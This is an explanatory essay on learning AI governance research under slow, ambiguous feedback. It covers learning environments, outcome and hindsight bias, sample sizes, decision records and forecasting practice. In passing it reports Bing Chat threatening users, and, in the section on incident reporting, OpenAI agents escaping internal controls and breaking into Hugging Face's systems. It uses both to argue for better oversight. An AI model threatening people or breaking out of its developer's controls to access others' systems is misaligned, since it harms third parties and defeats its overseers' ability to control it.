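# Slow and ambiguous feedback in learning AI governance research

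## Why policy research rarely gets a clear verdict

AI governance research is the study of the laws, institutions, company policies and agreements that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Newcomers often learn it in a fellowship of about three months, in which an experienced researcher mentors them. By the end, a mentee has typically written one or two pieces for someone with the power to act on them, such as a memo for a legislator's staff or a comment on a regulator's draft rule. The mentor can tell whether the memo reads well, but in most cases neither of them will find out during the fellowship whether the advice was right.

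AI governance research requires at least three skills, and experience teaches some better than others. Forecasting means giving a probability to a specific event by a specific date, such as a 70% chance that a state legislature passes an AI bill before the end of next year. The forecaster eventually learns whether the event happened. Recommending means advising a particular decision-maker to take a specific action. Outcomes settle less here, because a bill can pass exactly as predicted and still be a bad bill. The third skill, choosing a question, comes before the other two. A mentee who spends three months on export controls for AI chips can't compare the result with the paper on liability law they could have written instead.

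The choice of question is probably the hardest of these to learn from experience. Karnofsky's *The Wicked Problem Experience* describes his attempt in 2007 to write up the first recommendations of GiveWell, a charity evaluator he had co-founded. He kept swinging between claims too strong to defend and claims too weak to be worth making. To support one of them, he set out to check the websites of 48 charities, which he expected to take eight hours. About three weeks later, he was 60% of the way through. He was "simultaneously trying to pose my question and answer it", and he had no outside standard for judging when he had the right question. When GiveWell began to move large amounts of money a few years later, it had no top charities in common with the 2007 list.

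### What stands between the advice and a verdict

For example, a mentee might write a memo urging a state legislature to require developers of the largest AI models to report serious incidents to a state agency within fifteen days.

The legislature may need two sessions to pass such a law, and the agency another year to write the rules. By the time the first reports arrive, the mentee has a different job, the models have changed, and the mentee no longer clearly remembers the reasoning behind the memo. Early results can be worse than none if they create false confidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) recall that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth launch in 1986, and that the good record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. If the legislature rejects the reporting law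 and two years pass without an incident, the mentee has learned very little about whether the law was needed.

Suppose instead that the law passes and serious incidents fall by a third. The law may have caused the drop, but so may better models or a large court award against one developer. The count may also have fallen because companies learned to define "serious" narrowly. Emergency-room physicians face a milder form of this problem. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, point out that a patient's outcome also depends on later treatment and the patient's own behaviour, so even a long-term outcome is an ambiguous guide to the first diagnosis. In AI policy, the people who could identify the causes often don't share the evidence. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in early 2023, the company patched the product, but Casper and colleagues complain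 that it never published a report on the technical and institutional choices behind the behaviour. A researcher who had warned that hurried releases would go wrong still could not tell whether hurry had caused this failure.

Even with full disclosure, researchers could not directly measure a policy's effect, which is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the policy. They can observe only what happened. Comparing a state that has a reporting law with a neighbouring state that doesn't is of limited help, because developers sell the same models in both, and a company that sets up an incident desk for one will probably use it for the other. The lack of an observable counterfactual also makes it hard to judge OpenAI's decision in 2019 to release GPT-2, an early language model, in stages.

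Much policy advice is never adopted, so its effects can't be observed. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models, appealing to the need for empirical evidence. Casper and colleagues cite the veto in arguing that too high a standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks. The veto can feel like vindication to the bill's opponents, but neither they nor its supporters got to see what the law would have done.

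Publishing a forecast can also change the outcome, which makes the forecast hard to judge. Suppose a mentee predicts that a certain company will quietly drop its promise to publish safety evaluations. If a journalist reports the forecast and the company keeps its promise as a result, the forecast will look wrong. A prediction that every company will soon break its voluntary commitments might instead come true because each company's managers read it and decide not to be the last to keep their word. The National Research Council's *Learning and Evaluation* (2011), a chapter on American intelligence analysts, lists self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions among the barriers to learning in that profession. Outsiders also misread the analysts' record. American analysts warned of Soviet instability throughout the Cold War's final year and correctly predicted the coup attempt of August 1991,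 yet many people remember the end of the Cold War as having taken the United States by surprise.

### Kind and wicked learning environments

Psychologists who study learning from experience have a vocabulary for such conditions. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, call an environment kind when feedback is accurate and plentiful and links outcomes directly to the judgements that led to them. In a wicked environment feedback is poor, misleading or missing. (Karnofsky means something else by the word: his wicked problems are ones with no settled goal. Choosing a research question is wicked in both senses.)

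The standard example of misleading feedback comes from the medical writer Lewis Thomas. In the early twentieth century, a physician in a New York hospital had a reputation for spotting typhoid fever before anyone else could. He believed that the disease showed in the tongue, so he felt each patient's tongue with his fingers and then predicted who would fall ill. He was invariably right, because he was carrying typhoid from patient to patient on his hands. He got clear feedback fairly quickly and many times over, which is nearly everything that a mentee in AI governance lacks. More feedback of that kind would only have made him surer of his method, so a learner needs more than fast feedback.

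Hogarth and colleagues compare the setting in which a person learns with the setting in which the person applies the lesson, and ask whether the information in the two matches. Random noise leaves an environment kind, though perhaps hard to predict in. Systematic mismatch makes it wicked. Their running example is a personnel manager who uses a test to select job candidates, and the manager's troubles carry over to policy work rather well:

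- The manager sees the performance only of the people who scored well enough to get the job. A mentee sees the effects only of advice that somebody adopted.
- New recruits get excellent mentors, which makes the selection test look better than it is. A recommendation that a powerful office takes up also gets that office's money and staff.
- The pool of applicants changes without the manager's knowledge. Lessons from regulating chatbots may fail for AI agents that send emails and spend money.
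- The manager goes by physical appearance, which has nothing to do with the job. The polish of a memo, or the fame of the think tank on its cover, can play the same part.

One remedy, on this view, is to build kind environments on purpose. In earlier work, two of the three researchers let people experience simulated outcomes of chance processes one after another. The participants then judged probabilities quite accurately on problems that people typically get wrong. Nobody can simulate a legislature that faithfully, so a mentee can use this remedy for only parts of the job.

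### When a researcher's intuition deserves trust

Much of what a mentor passes on is intuition, such as the sense that an argument will not survive a hearing or that an agency will never enforce a certain rule. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) set two conditions for trusting such intuitions. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Klein had studied fire commanders whose intuition was superb, but to their own surprise they mostly agreed. The first condition is that the environment has high validity, meaning that there are stable relations between cues a person could identify and the events that follow. The second is that the person has had an adequate opportunity to learn those relations, through long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". An environment can involve chance and still have high validity.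 In poker, for example, good bets pay off over many hands even though any one of them may lose.

Policy work fails the second condition wherever the obstacles above apply. On the first condition, Kahneman and Klein say that long-term forecasts of political events, like forecasts of individual share prices, are made in a close to zero-validity environment. They rely on the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that experienced experts made such political forecasts no better than untrained newspaper readers. Larrick and Feiler add that political events often arise from a unique set of conditions, which leaves no sample of similar cases to generalise from.

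That judgement concerns the long term, so it probably does not cover everything a mentee does. Predicting whether a committee will vote on a bill this spring is different from predicting what AI will have done to employment by 2040. Kahneman and Klein themselves think that professionals are usually expert at only some of the tasks in their field. Auditors who are good with accounts receivable, for instance, may be much worse at spotting fraud. Similarly, a mentor who has sat through forty hearings, and found out the same day whether each guess was right, may read a committee very well but have no better idea than the mentee whether the resulting law will reduce harm.

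The two judgements feel alike to the person making them. Confidence often depends more on how well the pieces of a story fit together than on the quality of the evidence for them. Kahneman saw this early in his career, when he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had negligible predictive value, but his sense of knowing each candidate did not weaken. A mentor's certainty about a draft is therefore poor evidence of the draft's quality. The mentee would do better to ask how many times the mentor has made that kind of judgement before, and how soon they learned whether they were right.

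### Judging advice by how things turned out

Researchers occasionally learn how a policy they advised on turned out, but the outcome alone doesn't show whether their advice was sound. Soundness depends on what they could have known when they gave the advice, while the outcome also depends on luck. For example, if a researcher advises a city on whether to test an AI model before using it to screen benefits applications, luck can affect how well the screening goes, whether or not the advice was sound.

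| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Good decision** | The city tests the model, finds a fault and repairs it. | The city tests the model properly, but a fault that no available test could detect harms applicants. |
| **Bad decision** | The city skips the test, and the model happens to work. | The city skips the test, and a fault that an ordinary test would have caught harms applicants. |

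A reviewer who sees only the outcome of a decision still has to work out whether the decision was a good one. Outcome bias is the error of judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known when it was made.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, demonstrated people's tendency to judge a decision by its result, using 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania. Each student rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct, with the opposite decision inexcusable). In one case, a physician decides to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man. The operation would relieve his chest pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated this case twice, at widely separated points in the list. The operation succeeded in one version and the man died in the other,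 but the physician had the same information in both. The average rating was 0.85 after the success and −0.05 after the death, and the gap averaged 0.70 points across all seven matched pairs of cases. The researchers asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but those seven still showed the bias.

Baron and Hershey's sample of twenty students was small, and many of them remembered their first rating and repeated it. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, tested the heart case on 692 people online, fixed their main analyses in advance, and showed each person only one version. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after success and 0.45 after failure, a wider gap than in the original, though from a single scenario. Baron and Hershey's students mostly thought outcomes were irrelevant, while most of the later participants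 thought outcomes should count. Only 44 people thought they should not, and even they gave 1.71 after success and 0.96 after failure. So a mentee cannot assume that a future employer accepts the distinction in the table or applies it.

Outcomes are still useful evidence, and Baron and Hershey describe two proper uses for them. If a judge does not know what the decision-maker knew, a disaster is some reason to suspect a careless decision. In a series of similar decisions, outcomes also help correct the probabilities for the next one. Neither use applies much to a single policy memo with its reasons written out.

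Hindsight bias is the belief, after an event, that the event was more predictable than it was. It distorts a reviewer's idea of what the decision-maker could have known. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a 2003 reprint of a 1975 paper, Fischhoff gave students in Israel short passages about unfamiliar events, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. A "Before" group read only the passage. Four "After" groups read the same passage with an added sentence, which told each group that a different one of four possible endings was true, so three of the groups got a false report. Everyone then estimated the probability of each ending.

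Students in the Before group put the probability of a British victory at 33.8% on average, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57.2%, the largest shift in the experiment. The average estimate rose for all 24 reported outcomes, by a mean of 10.8 percentage points. The reports also changed which facts seemed relevant. Students rated the relevance of the fact that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses at 5.78 out of 7 if they had read of a British victory, but at 4.11 if they had read of a Gurkha victory. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they had not known the ending, and they still overestimated what they would have known.

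This paper's replication record is mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, from 2021, repeated the second experiment with 890 people. The failures, from 2024 and 2025, were both in studies that also examined depressive symptoms. The wider literature is more favourable. The review *Hindsight Bias* (2012) reports that more than 800 papers had featured the bias, and that researchers had found it in many countries, among young and old, and in areas as different as labour disputes and medical diagnosis. The number of papers is weak evidence because journals prefer positive results, but the range of findings fits an effect whose size varies with the task better than it fits no effect.

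Hindsight bias can make people learning a field overconfident. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) argues that people who do not notice how much an event taught them also underestimate how much they have left to learn. A mentee who reads an AI policy memo from 2023 will find some of its errors obvious and may conclude that such errors are easy to avoid. Outcome bias can add to hindsight bias. Baron and Hershey kept hindsight about probabilities out of their experiment by telling students the odds of each operation, but a think tank reviewing its old reports is not given the odds.

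### How many verdicts it would take

Even if somebody adopted every recommendation and each one promptly got an undisputed verdict of right or wrong, luck would still affect a mentee's record. A mentor might want to know how many verdicts it takes to tell a mentee who is right 60% of the time from one who is guessing and right 50% of the time.

The usual standards are a two-sided test at the 5% level, which wrongly flags a pure guesser one time in twenty, and 80% power, which means that the test detects the better mentee four times in five. With *p*₀ = 0.5 for the guesser and *p*₁ = 0.6 for the better mentee, the required number of verdicts is approximately

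$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{0.980 + 0.412}{0.1}\right)^2 \approx 194.$$

A fellowship yields only a few verdicts. At four recommendations every three months, a mentee would need about twelve years of uninterrupted fellowships to reach the 194 verdicts that would separate a 60% hit rate from guessing. With five verdicts, even a perfect score would not meet the 5% threshold, because a guesser gets all five right or all five wrong about 6% of the time. A guesser gets at least four of the five right 19% of the time, and a mentee with a 60% hit rate does so only 34% of the time. Larger differences in skill take fewer verdicts to detect, and about 47 would separate a 70% hit rate from guessing.

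Even these figures are somewhat optimistic, because the formula treats the verdicts as independent. One mentee's recommendations tend to rest on the same few beliefs, such as how fast AI is advancing or how companies respond to rules, and if one of those beliefs is false, many of the recommendations fail together. Pooling results across people helps. Larrick and Feiler observe that medical students, for example, start from thousands of past studies, so they do not have to learn everything from their own patients. Fifty mentees with four recommendations each would produce 200 verdicts, about enough to show whether a fellowship's advice as a whole beats guessing, but a mentor would still not know which of the fifty gives good advice.

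## Writing forecasts and recommendations so that they can be checked

A mentee can wait years to see whether a prediction in a memo comes true, and then find that its wording is too ambiguous for people to agree on whether it did. Ambiguous wording is probably the easiest obstacle to remove, and a mentee can fix much of it before the fellowship ends.

### What loose wording costs

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual survey of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them publicly a year later, which most forecasters don't do. Of the 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, it graded 33 as hits, 13 as partials and 23 as misses. The success rate is 48% if partials count as misses, 57% if they get half credit and 67% if they count as hits. Five of the ten forecasts from 2025 were partials, so the rate for that year ranges from 20% to 70%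 depending on how they are counted.

The original wordings, collected in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), explain some of this. One forecast was that AI agents would make a "meaningful" scientific discovery from start to finish. Several groups reported discoveries, people disagreed about their significance, and the graders gave the forecast a partial. They also gave a partial to a 2018 forecast that no "major" alternatives to deep learning would appear, adding that it was "not entirely clear how to evaluate this". By contrast, the forecast that ASML, which makes machines for producing chips, would reach a market value of $500 billion could be checked against the company's actual value, which was about $165 billion.

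Numerical thresholds help only if the grader applies them. In 2021 the forecasters predicted that an image-recognition model would match a leading model's 90.88% accuracy while using a tenth as many parameters (the values a model learns in training). A Google model then reached 89.53% with about a fifth as many parameters as the leading model. The forecasters graded this as a hit, although it missed both thresholds. Outsiders can catch the mistake because the forecasters publish the wording and their reasons.

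None of the 69 forecasts has a probability attached, so readers can't check whether the forecasters were right more often when they were more confident. Using a single deadline also makes it hard to separate errors about timing from errors about what would happen. In 2018 the forecasters predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between America and China. They marked this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. Two forecasts, of perhaps 10% by 2019 and 50% by 2022, would have separated the timing error from the insight.

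Grading is harder still for people who did not write the forecast. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that called artificial general intelligence by 2027 plausible. Nathan Delisle audited its growth arithmetic a year later and found the pace roughly right, and Jamie Harris reviewed the full range of claims in March 2026. A scorecard from mid-2026 covered eight predictions and listed three as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The prediction graded wrong was that open-source models would fade, leaving American companies with a lasting lead. Chinese open models were by then only months behind the best closed ones. But the prediction had held if it was read more narrowly, as a claim that the very best models would stay closed, and one reader objected that it was a miss but not a clear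 one. Each grader also chose which claims to grade. Concrete claims are the easiest to grade, so scorecards tend to cover numerical predictions and omit the strategic claims on which the advice rests.

Forecasters can also have trouble checking their own work. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* scenario, wrote a year-by-year story of AI up to 2026. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), Kokotajlo went through the story with Collier and thought he had overestimated how fast new chip factories would open. He added that his predictions were "insufficiently quantitative to really judge". He still defends the story form because writing it made him ask questions he would otherwise have missed. A mentee can write a story to find the claims that need numbers, and then add the numbers.

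### Turning the memo into a decision record

A decision record is a dated note of the advice, its reasons, its forecasts and what would show the advice to be wrong. The mentee keeps it separate from the memo, since a legislator's staff have no use for most of it, and gives the mentor a copy before the memo goes out. The copy matters because people misremember their earlier beliefs once they know the outcome, as Fischhoff's experiments showed.

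The first draft of the memo on incident reports, from December 2026, might end with a sentence that no event could show to be wrong: "Policymakers should require AI companies to report serious incidents promptly, which would make AI significantly safer."

The first step is to name the decision-maker and the action. For example, "policymakers" could become the chair of the technology committee in one state's senate, and "require" could become "introduce a bill by 1 March 2027". The chair will first ask what the bill would add to existing laws. California, New York and Illinois have already enacted laws that include incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's bill, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report, according to a California Assembly analysis. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's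 AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Developers sell the same models everywhere, so a fourth state that copied these rules would learn little that the other three did not already know.

The mentee therefore has to find something the existing laws miss. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped internal controls and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reports. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, cites this case and recommends that reporting laws also cover near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. The mentee now gives the chair narrower advice, which is to introduce a bill that makes developers report, within fifteen days, any case in which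 a frontier model gains unauthorised access to a computer system or escapes its developer's control, whether or not anyone is hurt. The bill can use New York's definition of a frontier model, which is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

This definition has to be in the record as well as in the bill. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus on what counts as an AI "incident" as of July 2025, so two honest graders could get very different totals for the same year.

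Next, the mentee lists the claims on which the advice depends. A quick test is to suppose that a claim is false and ask whether the advice would survive. If it would, the claim is decoration and can stay out of the record. The remaining claims are of three kinds:

- **What will happen anyway.** Existing state laws will keep missing most near misses, and Congress will not soon pass a law that makes the bill redundant.
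- **Whether the decision-maker will adopt the advice.** The chair will introduce the bill, and the governor will sign it with the near-miss clause intact.
- **What adoption would change.** Governments will publish lessons from near misses that would otherwise have stayed inside companies.

The original sentence ran all of these together, although the mentee can be right about one and wrong about the others.

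The third step is to add probabilities, dates and resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for deciding whether a forecast event happened. A good way to test a rule is to look for cases where it would give the wrong answer. In *Conditional Trees*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) had question writers draft several versions of each question. The writers then imagined events that would trigger a "yes" against the spirit of the question or wrongly leave it at "no".

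The claim about Congress is better worded to count any federal statute that requires frontier developers to report safety incidents to a federal agency. The wording "the FRONTIER Act passes" covers only one bill, which would create a national reporting duty and which LegiScan lists as pending in a House committee. Every pending bill expires when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If an identical bill later passed under a new name, the narrower forecast would still resolve as "no". The mentee also has to decide whether an executive order counts.

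The mentee can start from recent events when estimating the probability. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Later that month, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the election. Both articles cover only a few months, so they justify a low but not near-zero probability for 2027.

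The evidence must also be public. California and New York both exempt individual incident reports from their public records laws, so a forecast that "developers will report at least ten incidents" could come true without the mentee knowing. The mentee can instead tie a forecast to the annual report of anonymised, aggregated information that California's statute, in the text on Counsel Stack, requires from 1 January 2027. The forecast can name the California Office of Emergency Services' page *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* as the place to check, since it lists the report's due dates and has a column for filing dates. The memo's recommendations should also help produce public evidence. If the memo asks for a published yearly count of near misses, the new law will produce some of the feedback that the mentee needs.

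The claims then look like this, with invented probabilities:

| Kind of claim | Forecast | Probability | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyway | California's first annual report counts fewer than three critical safety incidents | 50% | The count in the report due 1 January 2027; void if there is no count by 30 June |
| Anyway | A federal statute requires frontier developers to report safety incidents to a federal agency | 15% | Signed by 31 December 2027, under any title; executive orders do not count |
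| Adoption | The chair introduces a bill that covers near misses | 60% | Legislature's website, 1 March 2027 |
| Adoption | The committee holds a hearing on the bill | 50% | Legislature's website, 31 May 2027 |
| Adoption | The governor signs the bill with the near-miss clause intact | 30% | 31 December 2028 |
| Effect | American government bodies publish findings on at least three near misses that developers had not disclosed | 60% if the governor signs, 30% if not | 31 December 2030; the mentor and one outsider judge what developers had disclosed |

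The effect claim is deliberately limited to the publication of findings, which is closer to what such a law directly does. The mentee's main concern is whether fewer people will be harmed, but too many other things affect that number. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's law in similar terms, as a way to generate evidence for later policy. The record should still include the mentee's reasons for expecting published findings to lead to less harm, and note that nothing in the table tests that step.

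The early indicators are the three forecasts that resolve within about six months. Statutory deadlines are a good source of more. For instance, if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, the Act would start three rulemakings, each with a 180-day deadline, according to Representative Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

Last, the mentee writes down which observations would change their mind and what they would then do. In this case, the mentee would drop the near-miss clause if they found that California's report already covered break-ins like the one at Hugging Face. They would withdraw the whole recommendation if a federal statute covered near misses. If the committee's staff said that companies would respond to the clause by investigating less, the mentee would rewrite it to protect companies that report early. An entry such as "new evidence about incident reporting" is useless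 because it doesn't commit the mentee to doing anything.

### Conditional forecasts and their two traps

The last row of the table is a pair of conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an event if another event happens first. They are the natural way to quantify what a policy would change, and people have used them on AI policy for some years.

*AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) describes a two-day workshop of about 20 people, run by Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI. The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030, and experts named developments that would push the world towards each. Together they ranked these developments and matched the top twenty or so with policies that the American government or the leading labs might adopt. Teams of technical experts,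 policy experts and at least one professional forecaster estimated the probabilities, with an average of five or six people per question.

One pair concerned rules to stop language models from calling themselves through their own programming interface. The participants feared that a model could use such calls to repeatedly improve the software around it. They put the chance of this at 90% without the rules and 67% with them, and gave the rules only a 7% chance of adoption by 2027.

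The first trap is that the 67%, the number the case for the policy depends on, had a 93% chance of never being tested. If the government does not adopt the rules, a scorer can compare the 90% with what happened but has to discard the 67%. This also weakens the incentive to think carefully about the 67%. Under the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between probabilities and outcomes, an honest answer is still the best one, but a careless answer about what follows from an unlikely event will almost never worsen the score.

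A mentee's recommendations face the same problem, because their claimed effects can be tested only if they are adopted. If ten recommendations each have a 30% chance of adoption, three will be adopted on average, and if the adoptions are independent, there is a 15% chance that one or none will be. A mentor needs about 194 verdicts to tell a 60% hit rate from guessing, as estimated in the last section, and at this rate of adoption that would take roughly 650 recommendations. Adopted recommendations are also not a random sample. Legislatures tend to adopt advice that is cheap or already popular, which may work better or worse than the rest.

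Even a branch that occurs tests only one of the two forecasts. If the governor signs the mentee's bill and the findings appear, that mildly supports the 60% but is no evidence about the 30%, and the case for the bill depends on the difference between them.

The second trap is treating a conditional probability as a causal effect. It is more serious than the first because it remains even if every probability is accurate. Aldred takes the gap between 90% and 67% as a reason to think that making the rules more likely could have a high impact, at least for people who worry about self-improving models. But a world in which Washington adopts such rules probably differs from ours in other ways. Its labs may be more cautious, for example, or its public more alarmed, and either could lower the risk without the rules.

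The mentee's own pair can show how large this problem gets. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a major AI accident in the next two years. The governor signs the bill with probability 60% after an accident and 10% otherwise, which gives the 30% in the table. Suppose also that the law has no effect whatever on publication. Congressional inquiries bring the near misses to light with probability 70% after an accident, and the chance is 20% without one. Of the worlds in which the governor signs, 80% have had an accident, against about 23% of the others. Then

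$$P(\text{findings} \mid \text{signed}) = 0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.60,$$

$$P(\text{findings} \mid \text{not signed}) \approx 0.23 \times 0.7 + 0.77 \times 0.2 \approx 0.31.$$

These are almost exactly the numbers in the record, from a law that does nothing. The accident causes both the law and the findings.

The AI Pathways participants recognized the first half of this mechanism. They estimated a 30% chance that the US would limit computing power for AI training by 2025 if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first, and a 10% chance otherwise. They reasoned that such a catastrophe would win support for policies that were politically infeasible at the time.

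There are three partial remedies. The mentee can estimate how likely the findings would be if a coin toss made the bill law, and how likely they would be if the toss blocked it. A coin toss has no connection with accidents, so the gap between these two answers is an estimate of the bill's effect, though nobody can score it directly. The mentee can also give one pair of forecasts for worlds with a major accident, the common cause, and another pair for worlds without one. In the example above, the two forecasts in each pair would be equal. Finally, three states already have reporting laws, so the mentee can forecast what those laws will produce in 2027. These forecasts will resolve whatever the chair decides, although near misses are exactly what the existing laws leave out.

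The workshop's participants gave a 15% chance to "required reporting of large training runs by 2026". Five months later, President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to report such runs to the federal government, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. It is unclear whether the forecast event happened, because the wording doesn't specify whether an executive order counts or whether the requirement had to last until the deadline.

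### Choosing early indicators

A mentee could write dozens of forecasts that resolve by summer and learn nothing about the advice from most of them. The conditional-trees study by McCaslin and colleagues is the most careful attempt so far to find the few that matter, though it asks whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, a much larger question than one about a state bill.

The researchers interviewed 24 people for about an hour each. Twenty-one were experts on AI or related fields, and three were superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-term forecasts. Each interviewee gave a probability of extinction, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change that probability. They usually worked through three dates in order, so their answers formed a tree with extinction or survival at the ends of its branches. The research team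 turned the suggested events into 75 questions with full resolution criteria, and eight superforecasters rated the questions.

The ratings are based on the value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to a question to change their belief. An event that would change the belief a lot still scores low if it will almost certainly not happen. The study used a measure from information theory, but the average shift in percentage points is good enough for a mentee.

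For instance, the mentee puts the chance of published findings at 60% if the governor signs. If California's first report counts fewer than three incidents, despite several well-known break-ins in 2026, the existing law is probably missing most incidents, and a near-miss law would have more to reveal. The mentee would then raise the forecast to 75%, but would lower it to 45% if the report counts three or more. The two results are equally likely, so the expected shift is 15 points. A whistleblower proving by June that a developer hid a fatal accident would be more dramatic and might raise the forecast to 90%, but the probability of that is 2%, so the expected shift is only about one point. The mentee should therefore record California's report as the indicator to watch.

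McCaslin and colleagues compared the questions from their interviews with popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average (*p* = 0.025). Among those due to resolve later, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant. Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison were more informative than all ten platform questions. The comparison was a little uneven, since platform users choose questions that interest them and are not looking for clues about extinction. Even the best interview question would remove only about 6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty, compared with about 0.3% for the best platform question.

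With eight raters, one person can also decide a ranking. The top question for 2030 was whether AI systems would keep large numbers of people from their money, from voting or from moving freely, and much of its score came from one rater's strong opinion. Every question had at least one rater who would learn little or nothing from the answer. The researchers' quick first screening did not work well either. They had randomly picked two questions that ranked low in the screening and added them to the set, and the experts later rated one of these, about AI systems making purchases on their own, the second most informative for 2030.

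The study also measures only how people expect to change their minds. Nobody knows yet whether they will change them that way, and the researchers suggest checking when the first questions resolve in 2030. The researchers did not ask whether the links in the trees were causal, so a high score identifies a good warning sign but not necessarily a useful target for policy.

More than 20 interviews and 75 questions are far too many for a mentee, and the researchers recommend writing only one or two questions per interview in future. A mentee could run one such interview with the mentor, asking which events before the summer would most change the mentor's view of the memo and by how much. If the mentor can't name any, early indicators will not settle a disagreement between mentor and mentee about the draft.

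## Forecasting practice with fast scores

The half-dozen forecasts in the mentee's decision record resolve between early 2027 and the end of 2030, and they are too few to show whether events the mentee calls 60% likely happen about 60% of the time. To check this during a three-month fellowship, the mentee needs a few dozen more questions that resolve within days or months. Skill at such questions may not improve anyone's policy advice, but forecasting them is the only part of the job where a beginner can quickly get many clear results.

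### A weekly routine

A mentee who is willing to forecast on any subject can easily find questions. Metaculus (2026) publishes new ones every week for the Metaculus Cup, a public tournament whose current season runs from 28 August 2026 to 1 January 2027. Questions close to AI governance are scarcer. The developers of *Quantified Intuitions*, a website for practising probability judgements, had earlier tried to get strong forecasters to answer questions that mattered to research. The pilot went poorly, partly because it was hard to write resolvable questions about the points on which AI governance disputes depend. A mentee will probably need a mixture, say three tournament questions a week and two homemade ones about events related to the memo's topic, with resolution criteria as strict as those in the decision record. That gives 50 questions in ten weeks.

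One homemade question might be whether the California Office of Emergency Services will show a filing date for its first annual incident report by 15 January 2027. The mentee answers before seeing anyone else's forecast. Metaculus tells its own forecasting bots to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one scenario that ends in "no" and one that ends in "yes". It also reminds them that the world mostly changes slowly. These instructions make a useful checklist for the mentee, who then records a probability, such as 70%, with two lines of reasons and the date.

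The mentee then compares forecasts with colleagues. Suppose two colleagues said 40% and 45%, and one of them had looked up twenty similar reports by state agencies and found that half were late. The mentee moves to 55%. There is good evidence that this step improves accuracy. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years of the Good Judgment Project, a university team that competed in a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. The project randomly assigned volunteers to different ways of working. Those who could see the spread of other people's forecasts did better than those who worked in isolation, and those who could discuss their reasons in teams did better still. But someone who can see other forecasts can also just copy them, so the mentee keeps the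 original 70% in the log and scores it separately from the 55%.

Many beginners forecast once and then forget the question. In the project's second year, members of ordinary teams made an average of 1.6 predictions per question, while superforecasters made 7.8. Failing to update hurt accuracy because early forecasts were less reliable. When forecasters said 100% in the first fifth of the time a question was open, they were right only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% in the last fifth. Fifteen minutes every Friday is probably enough for a mentee to review the open questions and update their forecasts based on the week's news.

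After a question resolves, the mentee scores it and records what kind of error it was, if any. Ajeya Cotra did this on Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, with predictions for 2025 that she had registered in December 2024. Her predictions were too high on almost every benchmark and much too low on revenue. She expected the combined annualised revenue of three leading AI companies to rise from $4.5 billion to about $17 billion, and it reached about $30.5 billion. At first she thought she had misread the question, which asked for December's revenue times twelve, not the year's total. Then she realised that she must have multiplied the starting figure by a growth rate, and a friend who looked into it thought the starting figure should have been $6.4 billion. If so, revenue grew almost fivefold when she had predicted almost fourfold, a fairly ordinary miss.

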